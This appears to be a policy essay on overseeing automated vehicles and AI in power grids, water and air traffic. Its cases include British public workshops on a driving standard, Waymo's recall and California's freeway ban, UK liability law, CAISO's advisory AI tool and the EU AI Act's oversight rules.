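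In its consultation paper, the department says that a careful and competent driver is better than average. That explanation had won people over, but the department left it out of the part of the draft that sets the standard. Anyone who reads only the final statement could misunderstand it as participants did at first. The department could fix this by adding a sentence.

The researchers also recommended testing the wording on a representative sample of the public. In June the department published the draft and asked for written replies, which again favors organizations. A non-driver in Acle is unlikely to have anyone to tell her about the consultation or pass on her comments, but insurance brokers do. BIBA (2026), which represents them, told its members about the consultation the day after it opened and offered to include their comments in its response.

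### What the polls add

In YouGov's November 2026 poll, *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73 percent uneasy about driverless cars. In The Harris Poll UK's *We’ll Try Driverless Taxis Before We Trust Them*, 49 percent thought driverless taxis would be less safe than ordinary ones, and 28 percent thought they would be safer. By contrast, none of the groups in the six workshops expected automated vehicles to make the roads more dangerous. People who had time to question an expert seem to have become more optimistic about safety.

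People can think the rules for driverless vehicles are strict enough and still not want the vehicles. When facilitators asked about riding a driverless bus, most of the Stirling drivers wanted to see data first, while the Leicester groups were mostly willing to try one. Some participants also asked who would deal with trouble among the passengers.

Familiarity matters too. According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*, most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a staff member on board. The Docklands Light Railway has run automated trains in London since 1987, with an attendant on each. *Understanding safety perceptions, trust, and acceptance of autonomous shuttles* (2026) likewise found that visible human supervision strongly influences whether people accept a shuttle before they have used one. Workshop participants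 said they would want less proof once the vehicles were familiar. An authority that asks only once, before launch, may therefore get a more cautious answer than it would a year later.

Poll results can also shift a lot without any discussion. DWF's *Is public confidence slowing the development of self driving cars* (2025) describes an earlier DG Cities survey in which support for automated vehicles rose from under 50 percent to nearly 75 percent when people heard that the vehicles could reduce deaths and serious injuries. One piece of favorable information shifted support by about 25 points, compared with a 35-point shift on a different question after a workshop. A large shift is therefore weak evidence that people have weighed both sides.

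### Narrower questions over time

Earlier British exercises asked broader questions. The Department for Transport ran the *CAV public acceptability dialogue* with Sciencewise, a public dialogue program, and the foreword opens with the claim that Britain is "on the verge of a transport revolution". The department's *Great self driving exploration* combined discussions and a survey with rides in self-driving vehicles, and recorded participants' brain activity. Autonomous Vehicle International quotes a participant in the market town of Alnwick who thought the existing buses were appalling and could imagine a shuttle to the station or the supermarket. A researcher on the project said it had asked whether and how such vehicles could benefit local transport.

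The 2026 workshops mostly asked how to define and demonstrate one standard. This focus was more useful to officials drafting the principles, but left participants less room to say what they wanted the vehicles for. The University of Leeds had explored that question more widely in eight workshops in 2024, covering private and shared vehicles. *Public Views on Connected Autonomous Vehicles A Multi-Method Study*, a working paper by Cass, Brown and colleagues, concludes that the public's priorities differ from those of policy-makers and developers.

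### Is this just persuasion?

The department that commissioned the workshops wants automated vehicles to succeed, and DG Cities also studies how to win people over. Lara Suraci, who co-wrote the workshop report, asked in an earlier article for the company whether it was possible to shift public opinion on automated cars. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* also considers how the findings might inform messaging. The published workshop plan includes an expert, but no taxi driver and no firefighter who has dealt with a stalled robotaxi.

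Participants still reached conclusions that companies would not have chosen, such as distrust of manufacturers' evidence, and the report prints these prominently. A better defense would be to vary the briefing, which could mean that half the groups hear from a firefighter and a taxi driver as well as the expert. If both halves reached similar conclusions, the sponsor's choice of speakers would matter much less.

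The 84 people recruited don't represent Britain, as the report acknowledges, so its results can't be used to claim that 73 percent of the country supports the standard. But the rise in support from 38 to 73 percent is too large to put down to chance in a group this size. Even a small group can also show that people misread a phrase on which a law depends.

The most serious complaint is that the government had already made the main decisions. Parliament chose the "careful and competent" standard in 2024. According to BusinessLDN (2026), a business group, regulations already in force allow passenger services with or without a safety driver. Applications for the pilot scheme opened a month before the research came out. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, the transport writer Christian Wolmar (2026) complains that there has been no informed national discussion of what driverless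 cars would mean, and that central government, not Transport for London, sets the timetable.

Voters elected the Parliament that passed the law, and important local decisions remain open. Transport for London has approved a one-year trial of up to 15 vehicles, with a licensed driver at the wheel. The London Assembly's transport committee said it would not expect the agency to consent to fully autonomous operation yet. A workshop held before the agency decides on that could still influence whether the vehicles run without a driver, and on which streets.

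Its conclusions should not be binding, because voters can't remove 84 recruited people who get it wrong. But the authority could promise to answer each recommendation in writing before it decides. The department came close when it gave reasons for rejecting a numerical target. Polls can also add pressure. In the London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026), the committee's chair, Caroline Russell, urged the department and Transport for London to "sit up and take our survey results seriously".

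### What to ask residents and what to ask engineers

Several groups wanted video of vehicles handling difficult situations, because "seeing is believing". Others liked the idea of an advanced driving test. Both would help a company explain its vehicle to the public, but they are weaker as proof. A company can pick its best video, and a driving test reveals less about software than about a human driver. Engineers should decide how many night tests a bus needs and whether a simulator is accurate enough.

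Residents are better placed to judge whether a city should accept driverless buses that injure fewer people overall but twice as many cyclists. Under the draft principles, vehicles should avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to one group, but the principles don't define the term. The workshop report describes no exercise in which people had to trade one group's safety against another's. A city could bring bus passengers and cyclists together, give them the engineers' figures, and ask whether they would accept the new buses and whether a protected cycle lane would change their answer.

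Residents could also discuss what the technology is for. In December 2026, the London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* called on the mayor and Transport for London to study a model led by public transport. Engineers can estimate the ridership and cost of driverless night buses, but they have no special authority on whether London should have more night buses or more robotaxis.

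## Whether permission can be taken back, and who answers for harm

Even a regulator that carefully consults residents and reads test results will sometimes approve a service that turns out worse than expected. The service stays under public control only if the regulator can later narrow or withdraw its approval. California narrowed Waymo's approval in November 2026, when it barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

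### Waymo stops itself

On April 11 and 19, 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway construction zones six times, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. SFist (2026) quotes a passenger who wrote that week that his car "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" while police chased it.

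Two internal Waymo bodies made these decisions. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents and again on May 19, and on June 8 the Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo owns them all, so it carried out the recall by updating their software between June 16 and June 29. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) notes that this was the company's second recall in just over a month. The earlier one concerned cars that might drive into flooded roads.

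The new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Its cars began returning to freeways on June 25. Public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix in late July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected them to resume in the Bay Area within days.

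Waymo called the May pause voluntary and began it within a day of the Bay Area incidents. It also decided for itself when the problem was fixed. Federal law doesn't require a company to prove a recall repair to NHTSA before its cars go back on the road. In the version of the report that NHTSA received on June 17, Waymo promised "software improvements" in general terms. The version explaining what the software did is dated July 2, a week after the cars began returning to freeways.

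### The state stops Waymo

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow all lanes together. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

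California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing on November 11, and the public learned of the order on November 17. The department found that the freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A spokesperson told KQED that the traffic break also contributed to the order (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

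Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents". It stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Rides on ordinary streets continued in all its markets.

To get the order lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating limits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV will review the evidence and decide, but it set no date and had not announced any change by early December.

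In the summer, Waymo decided when its repair was good enough. In California the department now makes that decision, but in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, Waymo can end its pause when it chooses unless another authority intervenes. The fault first appeared in Arizona, and road crews there still depend on Waymo's judgment.

### Sixteen incursions and no injuries

The state acted before anyone had been hurt. Waymo's crash record wasn't enough to decide the matter, because it excludes freeways and incidents without a collision. Road workers can't watch for cars traveling at 55 miles per hour, or about 25 meters a second, while they work, so they rely on drivers to stay outside the cones.

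In the incidents that Waymo and the state have described, a total of 16 cars entered construction zones, and no one was injured. That is weak evidence that the next road crew would be safe. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 16 entries without an injury are consistent with a chance of injury as high as 17 percent each time. The evidence is even weaker than that suggests, because seven of the cars made the same mistake on the same day and are hardly independent tests.

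It is harder to tell how well the summer's repair worked. Thirteen of the 16 incursions happened in less than six weeks in April and May. The other three happened in the 14 weeks after public freeway rides resumed, so the new software may have prevented most incursions. Judging the repair requires knowing how many construction zones the cars handled correctly. Three failures in 10,000 zones would suggest a rare fault, while three in 300 would be alarming. The department's public statement does not include that number. Waymo should have it, and the department could require the company to publish it before the cars return.

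The recall repair may not cover every traffic break. The software improved how a car responds to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, but police can run a traffic break on an open freeway.

The ban also creates risk by moving freeway trips onto ordinary streets. If a tenth of Waymo's half-million weekly rides used freeways, and each of those now covers ten miles of ordinary streets instead, the ban adds 500,000 street miles a week. At Waymo's rate on city streets, about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that would mean one more injury crash roughly every three weeks, minus any the cars would have had on the freeway. Most of those crashes would probably be minor, while a car that hits a road crew at 55 miles per hour could kill several people. The ban is easy to defend as a temporary measure, since one repair had already failed to remove the fault.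 It would be harder to defend after a year if the department had still not said what evidence would be enough to lift it.

### California's tools

| Tool | Who uses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | Police | Reports a traffic violation to the company |
| Emergency exclusion zone | Local emergency officials | Keeps automated vehicles out of an area during an incident |
| Targeted restriction | DMV | Limits fleet size, place, speed or weather |
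| Suspension or revocation | DMV | Stops testing or service |

Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, a police officer who stops a car with no driver to ticket can issue a notice of noncompliance. The law doesn't set a fine for these notices, so they matter mainly as evidence. Forty notices for the same illegal turn show a software fault that a single notice wouldn't, and the Department of Motor Vehicles can then act without waiting for a crash.

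The exclusion zones give local officials binding power over robotaxis, which California cities otherwise mostly lack. A fire chief can close off several blocks, and a company that ignores the order may face restrictions or suspension. The company has two minutes to tell its cars to leave, but the cars may take longer to do so, because the California DMV worded the rule to require "direction to its fleet" after commenters objected that its draft went beyond the statute. The power lasts only as long as the emergency, so it is much weaker than the veto San Diego wants.

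The rules that California adopted in April 2026 gave the department the power to impose targeted restrictions, and the freeway order shows why they are useful. A regulator that can only shut down an entire service will hesitate to act on 16 incursions that injured no one. By barring the cars from freeways, the department dealt with most of the danger, and most riders could still travel, though more slowly. It could also keep cars off the road in fog, or hold a fleet at 500 vehicles until the company answers emergency crews fast enough.

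In the most serious cases, the department can revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" or an "imminent hazard", according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. The state's rules provide for hearings on suspensions and revocations. California restricted Waymo six days after its cars entered the closure on Route 101. Waymo could have kept operating longer under Texas's slower procedure.

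### A cyclist with a broken leg

Suppose a robotaxi turns across a bike lane and hits a cyclist, breaking her leg. She will want somebody to pay her medical bills, and other cyclists will want somebody to fix how the car drives.

In California, the operator of a driverless car is legally whoever caused the driving system to engage, which in a robotaxi service is probably the company. The cyclist can sue it, arguing that it was careless or that the driving system was defective. To get its permit, the company had to show that it could pay court judgments against it. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lets it do so with insurance, a surety bond or proof that it can insure itself. The state's minimum of $5 million is far more than a broken leg would require, but it would not cover a fault that injured 50 people in one evening.

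The cyclist also has to prove what the car did. California requires a recorder that stores sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. The data should show whether the car detected her, but the requirement doesn't cover the time after impact, when the Cruise car dragged a woman along the street in 2023. It also doesn't help a road worker whom a car narrowly misses, because there is no collision.

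Britain's permanent rules, once they are in force, will spare the cyclist much of this argument. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim. She doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless, though the insurer can pay less if she was partly at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the maker, and it is better equipped to do this than the cyclist because it has more money and better engineers.

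Compensating an injured cyclist doesn't correct the fault in the car, so the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how an authorized vehicle drives. The company must be of good repute and have sound finances. If its cars keep turning across bike lanes, the government can order it to correct the fault, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorization. Where nobody in the vehicle is expected to take over, a licensed operator is also responsible for matters such as overseeing the journey. One company can fill both roles.

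The 2024 Act also protects a person at the wheel from prosecution for how the car drives while it is driving itself, although they keep other duties, such as insuring it. Kiener proposed that somebody declare in advance that they will answer for an automated system, and the British scheme does roughly this by law. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give the government false safety information or to withhold information relevant to safety. The maximum sentence is longer if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result.

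Withdrawing a permit deters a company more than a fine does, but it also hurts the company's riders, so officials will be reluctant to do it.

### The people inside the company

When a company pays a fine, the people who made the bad decision may lose nothing. They may also escape blame if someone else is easier to accuse, as in Tempe, where prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber.

Remote assistants could become the next easy targets for blame. In a hypothetical case, an assistant has ten seconds to decide from the car's camera images whether a stalled car may proceed past some cones. She clears it, and it enters a construction zone. She deserves some of the blame if she was watching television, but if she followed her training and the image didn't show the workers, the blame belongs to whoever decided that ten seconds and a camera image were enough.

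Waymo's recall report is unusually clear about which bodies make such decisions. The Field Safety Committee stopped the freeway trips and the Safety Board ordered the recall, but the report doesn't name the members of either. A committee can make better decisions than one person, because an engineer who knows about a fault can warn a manager who wants to expand. But if every member approves a return to the freeway and it goes wrong, each member can blame the others.

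Before cars return to a freeway, a regulator could ask one executive to sign a statement that she has read the evidence, understands the repair and accepts responsibility for the decision. This would satisfy the tracing condition for meaningful human control. She should face punishment only for what she knew or should have found out. Otherwise, sensible people would refuse the job, and the company would give it to someone with less to lose.

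### The officials who approved it

Officials who approve a service rarely have to pay if it hurts somebody. California law protects public agencies and their employees from lawsuits over injuries caused by granting a permit or failing to revoke one, when the law leaves the decision to their judgment. Federal officials have similar protection. After a fire aboard a Boeing 707 near Paris in 1973 killed more than 120 people, victims' families and the airline sued the U.S. government for certifying the aircraft. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), holding that Congress had shielded this kind of regulatory judgment from lawsuits.

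There is good reason to protect officials from personal liability, because an official who could lose her house over any permit would refuse them all, including permits for cars that would save lives. But the protection means that officials answer for their approvals mainly by having to explain them, and by losing their jobs if the explanation is bad enough.

That works best when people can tell who made the decision. When the California Public Utilities Commission decided on San Francisco's robotaxis in August 2023, each commissioner voted in public. Three years later, Waymo needed the commission to approve a passenger safety plan before it could serve a much larger area and use a new vehicle. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that a staff division approved the plan by letter on August 14. The DMV had already approved the larger area and the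 vehicle.

Commissions normally delegate such decisions to staff, since voting on every safety plan would leave little time for other work. This commission had set the rules for delegation in earlier votes. Still, the staff approved the expansion only weeks after the cars had begun returning to freeways, and few Californians could name anyone who would have to defend the decision. The governor appoints the commissioners to six-year terms, so voters can object only indirectly.

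An inquiry after a serious crash can hold officials to account without making them pay compensation. The Tempe investigators, for example, criticized Arizona as well as Uber. Britain's 2024 Act provides for inspectors who will investigate incidents involving automated vehicles to prevent others, without assigning blame. The transport secretary, who also authorizes the vehicles, will appoint them. Britain appoints its rail and air accident investigators in a similar way, and they have earned a reputation for independence, so the arrangement can work, but its first real test will come when an inspector has to report that the minister should have refused to authorize a vehicle.

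### When a city depends on the service

A regulator may have all the legal power it needs and still be unable to use it. London came close to this with Uber. In September 2017, Transport for London refused to renew Uber's license, citing how the company reported serious crimes and checked its drivers. More than 800,000 people signed a petition in Uber's support. The law let Uber keep operating while it appealed, and in June 2018 a court gave it a 15-month license. Transport for London refused again in November 2019, after finding that unauthorized drivers had carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips, but Uber kept operating until a court granted it another license the following year.

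The refusals still led Uber to change its management and its checks on drivers to win in court. A threat to withdraw permission can therefore improve a service even if the service never stops. But the threat works only if the company believes it might lose, and a company that carries half a city to work has less reason to believe that.

Most Californians could still get around without robotaxis. Waymo gives 357,000 rides a week in the state, or about 51,000 a day. If a ride-hailing driver gives 15 rides in a shift, about 3,400 drivers a day could cover those rides, and the state has hundreds of thousands of such drivers. Many riders would pay more or wait longer, and a blind man whom drivers keep canceling on would lose a service that human drivers might not replace.

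Taking robotaxis off the road could be much harder in ten years. If they gave ten times as many rides, a city would need ten times as many replacement drivers, after many drivers had quit. Other companies could not always fill the gap, because a fault in software or sensors that they all buy from one supplier might stop every fleet at once.

Public transit can become dependent faster, because a single contract can replace an entire network. Suppose a town hands its six bus routes to a company with driverless buses and lays off its own drivers. With 12 buses running 18 hours a day, the routes need 1,512 hours of driving a week, or 42 drivers at 36 hours each. If the town can hire and train six drivers a month, restoring the full service with human drivers takes seven months. A regulator who learns in January that the driverless buses sometimes fail to detect cyclists must then either keep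 the buses running or leave hospital staff without a bus until August, and she will be tempted to decide that the fault isn't so serious.

The town could avoid most of this by planning for withdrawal before it signs the contract. It could require buses with a steering wheel and pedals, which would rule out vehicles built like Tesla's Cybercab, and employ licensed attendants who each drive one trip a day to stay in practice. If the software lost its permit, the attendants could drive the buses the next morning, although the town would need others to help passengers. It could also keep two suppliers with different software, and make the contract end after three years unless the council votes to renew it.

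These precautions cost money, and some reduce the savings that made driverless buses attractive. A town that pays for 42 attendants has not saved much on drivers. It might reasonably keep only 12, enough to run the hospital route and a few rush-hour trips, and accept losing the rest of the service for a while. It could test the plan by switching off the driving software one Sunday a year and running the reduced timetable with the staff it has.

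## Whether the same reasoning holds for electricity, water and air traffic

Electricity, water and air traffic control also rely on automatic equipment, and somebody has to decide what AI may do there. Most of the arguments about transit also apply to these systems, but some of their equipment has to act before a person could notice the problem. A town can switch off its buses' driving software one Sunday a year to check that it could cope without it, but nobody can do that with a power grid.

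### Too fast for anyone to watch

When a tree touches a high-voltage line, a protective relay detects the surge of current and opens a circuit breaker, cutting power to the line in about a tenth of a second. Relays did this long before AI existed, and engineers would not want a person to approve each disconnection. People control the relay by setting how much current it allows and for how long.

Suppose a grid supplying 50,000 megawatts suddenly loses power stations that were producing 3,000. The remaining generators slow down, and the grid's frequency falls from its normal 60 cycles per second. If the spinning machines store enough energy to supply the whole grid for four seconds, the frequency starts to fall by 60 × 3,000 ÷ (2 × 4 × 50,000), or 0.45 cycles per second every second. Many North American grids start cutting off customers automatically at about 59.5 cycles per second. If nothing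 else responded, this grid would reach that frequency in 1.1 seconds.

The device cuts power to neighborhoods in an order that utility engineers set beforehand, and the engineers probably kept the hospital's circuit off the list. Setting that order is a value judgment, like choosing between injured passengers and injured cyclists. Few people in the neighborhoods at the top of the list know that they would lose power first.

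| Problem | Time to act | Who or what acts | What people settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a line | A tenth of a second | Relay | The current and delay that trigger it |
| Sudden loss of power stations | About a second | Automatic load shedding | Which customers lose power first |
| Overload that could spread | Up to 30 minutes | Certified operator | The limit, and her authority to cut off customers |
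| Planned maintenance | Days to months | Analysts | The checks that each request must pass |

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose a similar division for AI. They would let it balance a grid within milliseconds without human involvement if engineers have built in safeguards. A person would supervise steady operation and would have to approve each step in restoring service after a failure. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits. They argue for this division without testing it, but it is sensible because it depends on how long people have to act and how much harm a mistake would do.

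### A relay in Ohio

On August 14, 2003, alarm software failed at an Ohio utility, and its operators didn't realize they had stopped receiving alarms. Over the next two hours, several lines sagged into trees and shut down. The remaining lines carried more and more power, until a relay on one of them responded to the heavy load as if it were a short circuit and disconnected the line. Relays on other lines then did the same. Within about seven minutes, some 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

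The operators had the authority to prevent the blackout but didn't know they needed to use it. American and Canadian investigators concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron in time could have stopped the blackout, which eventually cut off about 40 times as much power. The relay worked as its engineers had set it.

Afterward, regulators changed the settings. Relays on important American lines must now tolerate at least 150 percent of the line's highest seasonal rating, with some exceptions. In 2005 Congress made reliability standards mandatory, which utilities had until then followed voluntarily. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

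Data centers are now testing this arrangement. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia led data centers using about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, leaving the grid with too much power. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) reports that NERC has seen such drops, and large swings in demand, happen within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". NERC ordered utilities and grid operators to report by August 3 on seven protective actions. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) then gave NERC until December 31 to submit binding standards for these loads. If operators can't respond in time, the public's representatives have to exercise control by writing the limits before the next fault.

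### What AI does in the control room

The best-documented use of AI agents in a grid control center in 2026 is reviewing maintenance requests. When a power station or line has to shut down for repairs, somebody must check that the grid can do without it that day. California's grid operator, CAISO, coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. It receives more than 700 new requests a day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of analysts' time, according to Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the AI tool.

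Each night the tool reviews more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes. It compares them with past outages, checks their effect on the grid and flags anything unusual. Other agents answer questions about procedures and cite their sources, or watch critical outages and raise an alert when conditions change. The agents called "autonomous" only analyze and advise. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision.

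CAISO itself seems to have approved the tool. CAISO's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* had described the project as a pilot that would speed up reviews if the prototype met its performance targets. Federal standards hold a grid operator responsible for its decisions whatever software it uses, and they don't require a regulator to approve a tool that only gives advice. This arrangement is reasonable as long as the human reviewers actually make the decisions.

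Whether they do depends on how they spend their time. Forty hours for 500 to 700 requests allows three to five minutes each, while the tool takes about a second. Suppose ten of each night's 500 requests would leave some area short of power, and the tool misses one problem in twenty. If reviewers look closely only at the requests it flags, they will approve a bad one about every second night. Later checks would probably catch it, since each request goes through several stages before the equipment shuts down. CAISO could also have analysts review 25 random requests each day without seeing the tool's answer. This would take about two hours and show how often the tool misses problems.

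Other American projects also keep AI in an advisory role. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the Energy Department is funding tools to support operators in real time. Choi, in *Control Room of the Future*, presents a national laboratory's language model for grid operators and an AI tool for handling alarms, and lists assisting the operator among AI's roles. A tool that sorts alarms could help a great deal when hundreds arrive together. It could also repeat the Ohio failure if it failed without warning and operators took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was stable. Operators need a signal from equipment that doesn't depend on the AI to confirm that alarms are still getting through.

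Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators saw automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Some were hesitant because of past experience with too many tools and outdated systems. Fifteen people are too few to represent the profession, but their worries fit what researchers know about the difficulty of monitoring automation.

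### Europe's rules for infrastructure

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest requirements on AI systems it classes as "high-risk". These include safety components in the management of road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

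The maker determines the intended purpose, and the new regulation's introduction excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or automation. Suppose a company sells a water utility an AI system that saves electricity by slowing the pumps at night. Its purpose is efficiency, so it has no safety function. But if it slowed the pumps too much, the pressure could fall and dirty groundwater could seep into the pipes, so the system should count as a safety component under the second half of the definition. A maker that read only the first half could easily conclude otherwise, and no outsider has to check that conclusion before the sale.

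Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. She should also be aware that people tend to trust machines too much. The utility using the system must give the job to someone with the necessary training and authority.

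Sharma and Pursiainen point out that none of this bans fully automated operation. Oversight has to suit the risk and the setting, and can include built-in limits the system cannot override. AI that balanced a power grid within milliseconds could therefore comply without a person approving each action. A stop button would help only if something else took over the balancing.

Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can require an independent assessor. The maker of a safety component for a power grid assesses its own compliance, much as American carmakers do. Boeing engineers also checked their own company's aircraft, but under the FAA's supervision. National authorities can investigate an AI system later and impose fines, but they may not notice it until after a blackout.

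Transport follows different routes:

| AI system | Main EU rules | Who checks before use |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-light control, if it is a safety component | AI Act | The maker |
| Driving system of a bus or robotaxi | Vehicle type approval | A national authority |
| Driving system of a mainline train | Railway law | A railway authority |
| Safety system for aircraft or air traffic control | Aviation law | Mainly aviation authorities |

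Most of the *EU AI Act* does not apply directly to vehicles, mainline trains or aviation. Instead, the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for those sectors. Article 109, for instance, adds this duty to a vehicle safety law. Article 14 could therefore apply directly to a junction's traffic lights but not to a driverless bus. The bus still gets the stricter review, because an authority has to examine it first. The EU's main railway directive excludes metros, so AI that drives a metro train seems to fall mostly under national law.

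None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027 for infrastructure and the other listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as elevators. The EU said technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which is a fair reason, since a maker can't assess itself against standards that don't exist.

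The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a maker puts a grid system on the market in November 2027, the requirements won't apply unless the system's design changes significantly. The maker can keep selling identical copies after the deadline without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, but those for private utilities have no such deadline, and control equipment can stay in service for decades.

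### What the security agencies advise

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives more practical advice. The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six allied countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and breakers.

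The agencies advise utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They warn specifically that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models can produce plausible but false information. They also advise utilities to test AI away from the live system first, set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people, and keep staff in practice at running the equipment by hand.

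A person can stay in the loop even when a relay acts in a tenth of a second, by reviewing changes to the relay's settings. The advice mainly concerns AI that learns from data, and most relays follow fixed rules. An AI system could study a year of storms and suggest a new relay setting. An engineer would have days to test the suggestion in a simulator and approve or reject it. The ordinary relay would then apply the approved setting at full speed.

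Some of the advice is meant to keep out attackers, because an AI system that can both read a plant's data and send it commands gives them a way in. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no standing connection back. This also limits the damage from the AI's own mistakes, since it can't control the pumps directly.

In May 2026, CISA and five partner agencies issued further guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision (CISA, 2026). They warned that agents could gain more access than intended and that it could become unclear who was accountable for the agents' actions. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies told organizations to deploy agents in stages and keep them under human oversight.

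The 2025 guidance is voluntary, which is its main weakness. A utility can ignore it without breaking any rule, unless another law requires the same thing. Reliability standards for American utilities were also voluntary until the 2003 blackout.

### Water has hours, aircraft have seconds

In February 2021 an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for lye jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and changed it back. Plants add small amounts of lye to make water less acidic. Officials blamed a hacker, but the FBI could not confirm an intrusion, and a former city manager later blamed an employee's mistake. The water would have taken more than a day to reach anyone's tap, and other alarms should have detected the change first.

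With that much time, a person can be a real safeguard. The plant could also fit a pump that physically can't deliver a dangerous dose, which would protect against a hacker, a careless employee or a faulty AI system. Software could then adjust the dose within that limit, which only an engineer could change.

Pilots may have only seconds to respond to a danger. On July 1, 2002, two aircraft were on course to collide above Überlingen, Germany. Each carried a collision-avoidance system that followed fixed rules and coordinated with the other aircraft's system. The systems directed the crew of a Russian airliner to climb and the crew of a cargo plane to descend. The only air traffic controller at work noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. They followed his instruction while the cargo crew followed their system's, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people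 aboard.

The Russian crew's instructions had not made it clear enough whether to follow the controller or the collision-avoidance system. The International Civil Aviation Organization, through which governments agree on aviation rules, has since stated explicitly that pilots should follow the system even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. People decided in advance that the system should take precedence, after thinking about it for far longer than a crew could. The same question arises for any AI that can contradict an operator, and the Überlingen collision shows the danger of leaving it unanswered.

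### Where buses are a poor guide

A bus that detects a fault can usually pull over, and a train can brake. A grid cannot stop safely, because a blackout shuts off water pumps, traffic lights and home ventilators. If an AI system that runs part of a grid loses its permission to operate, something else must therefore take over at once. This is fairly easy with an advisory tool if the people who could do its work are still there. CAISO's 40 hours of daily review would take five analysts working eight hours each. If CAISO had reassigned all five, it might hesitate to switch off a tool it had begun to doubt. New York audited its utilities' use of AI and found a risk in "growing dependency", according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

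Electrical failures also spread farther than transit failures. A stalled robotaxi blocks a street, whereas the trouble in Ohio reached New York and Ontario in minutes. Sharma and Pursiainen note that failures in electricity and communications often spread into other infrastructure, as when San Francisco's power failure disrupted its robotaxis. This weakens the case for local consent. A city has a good claim to refuse a taxi service on its own streets, but if Cleveland approved AI control of its part of the grid, people in Toronto would share the risk without any say. The decision belongs with a body that covers the whole connected grid, which is roughly the job FERC and NERC have.

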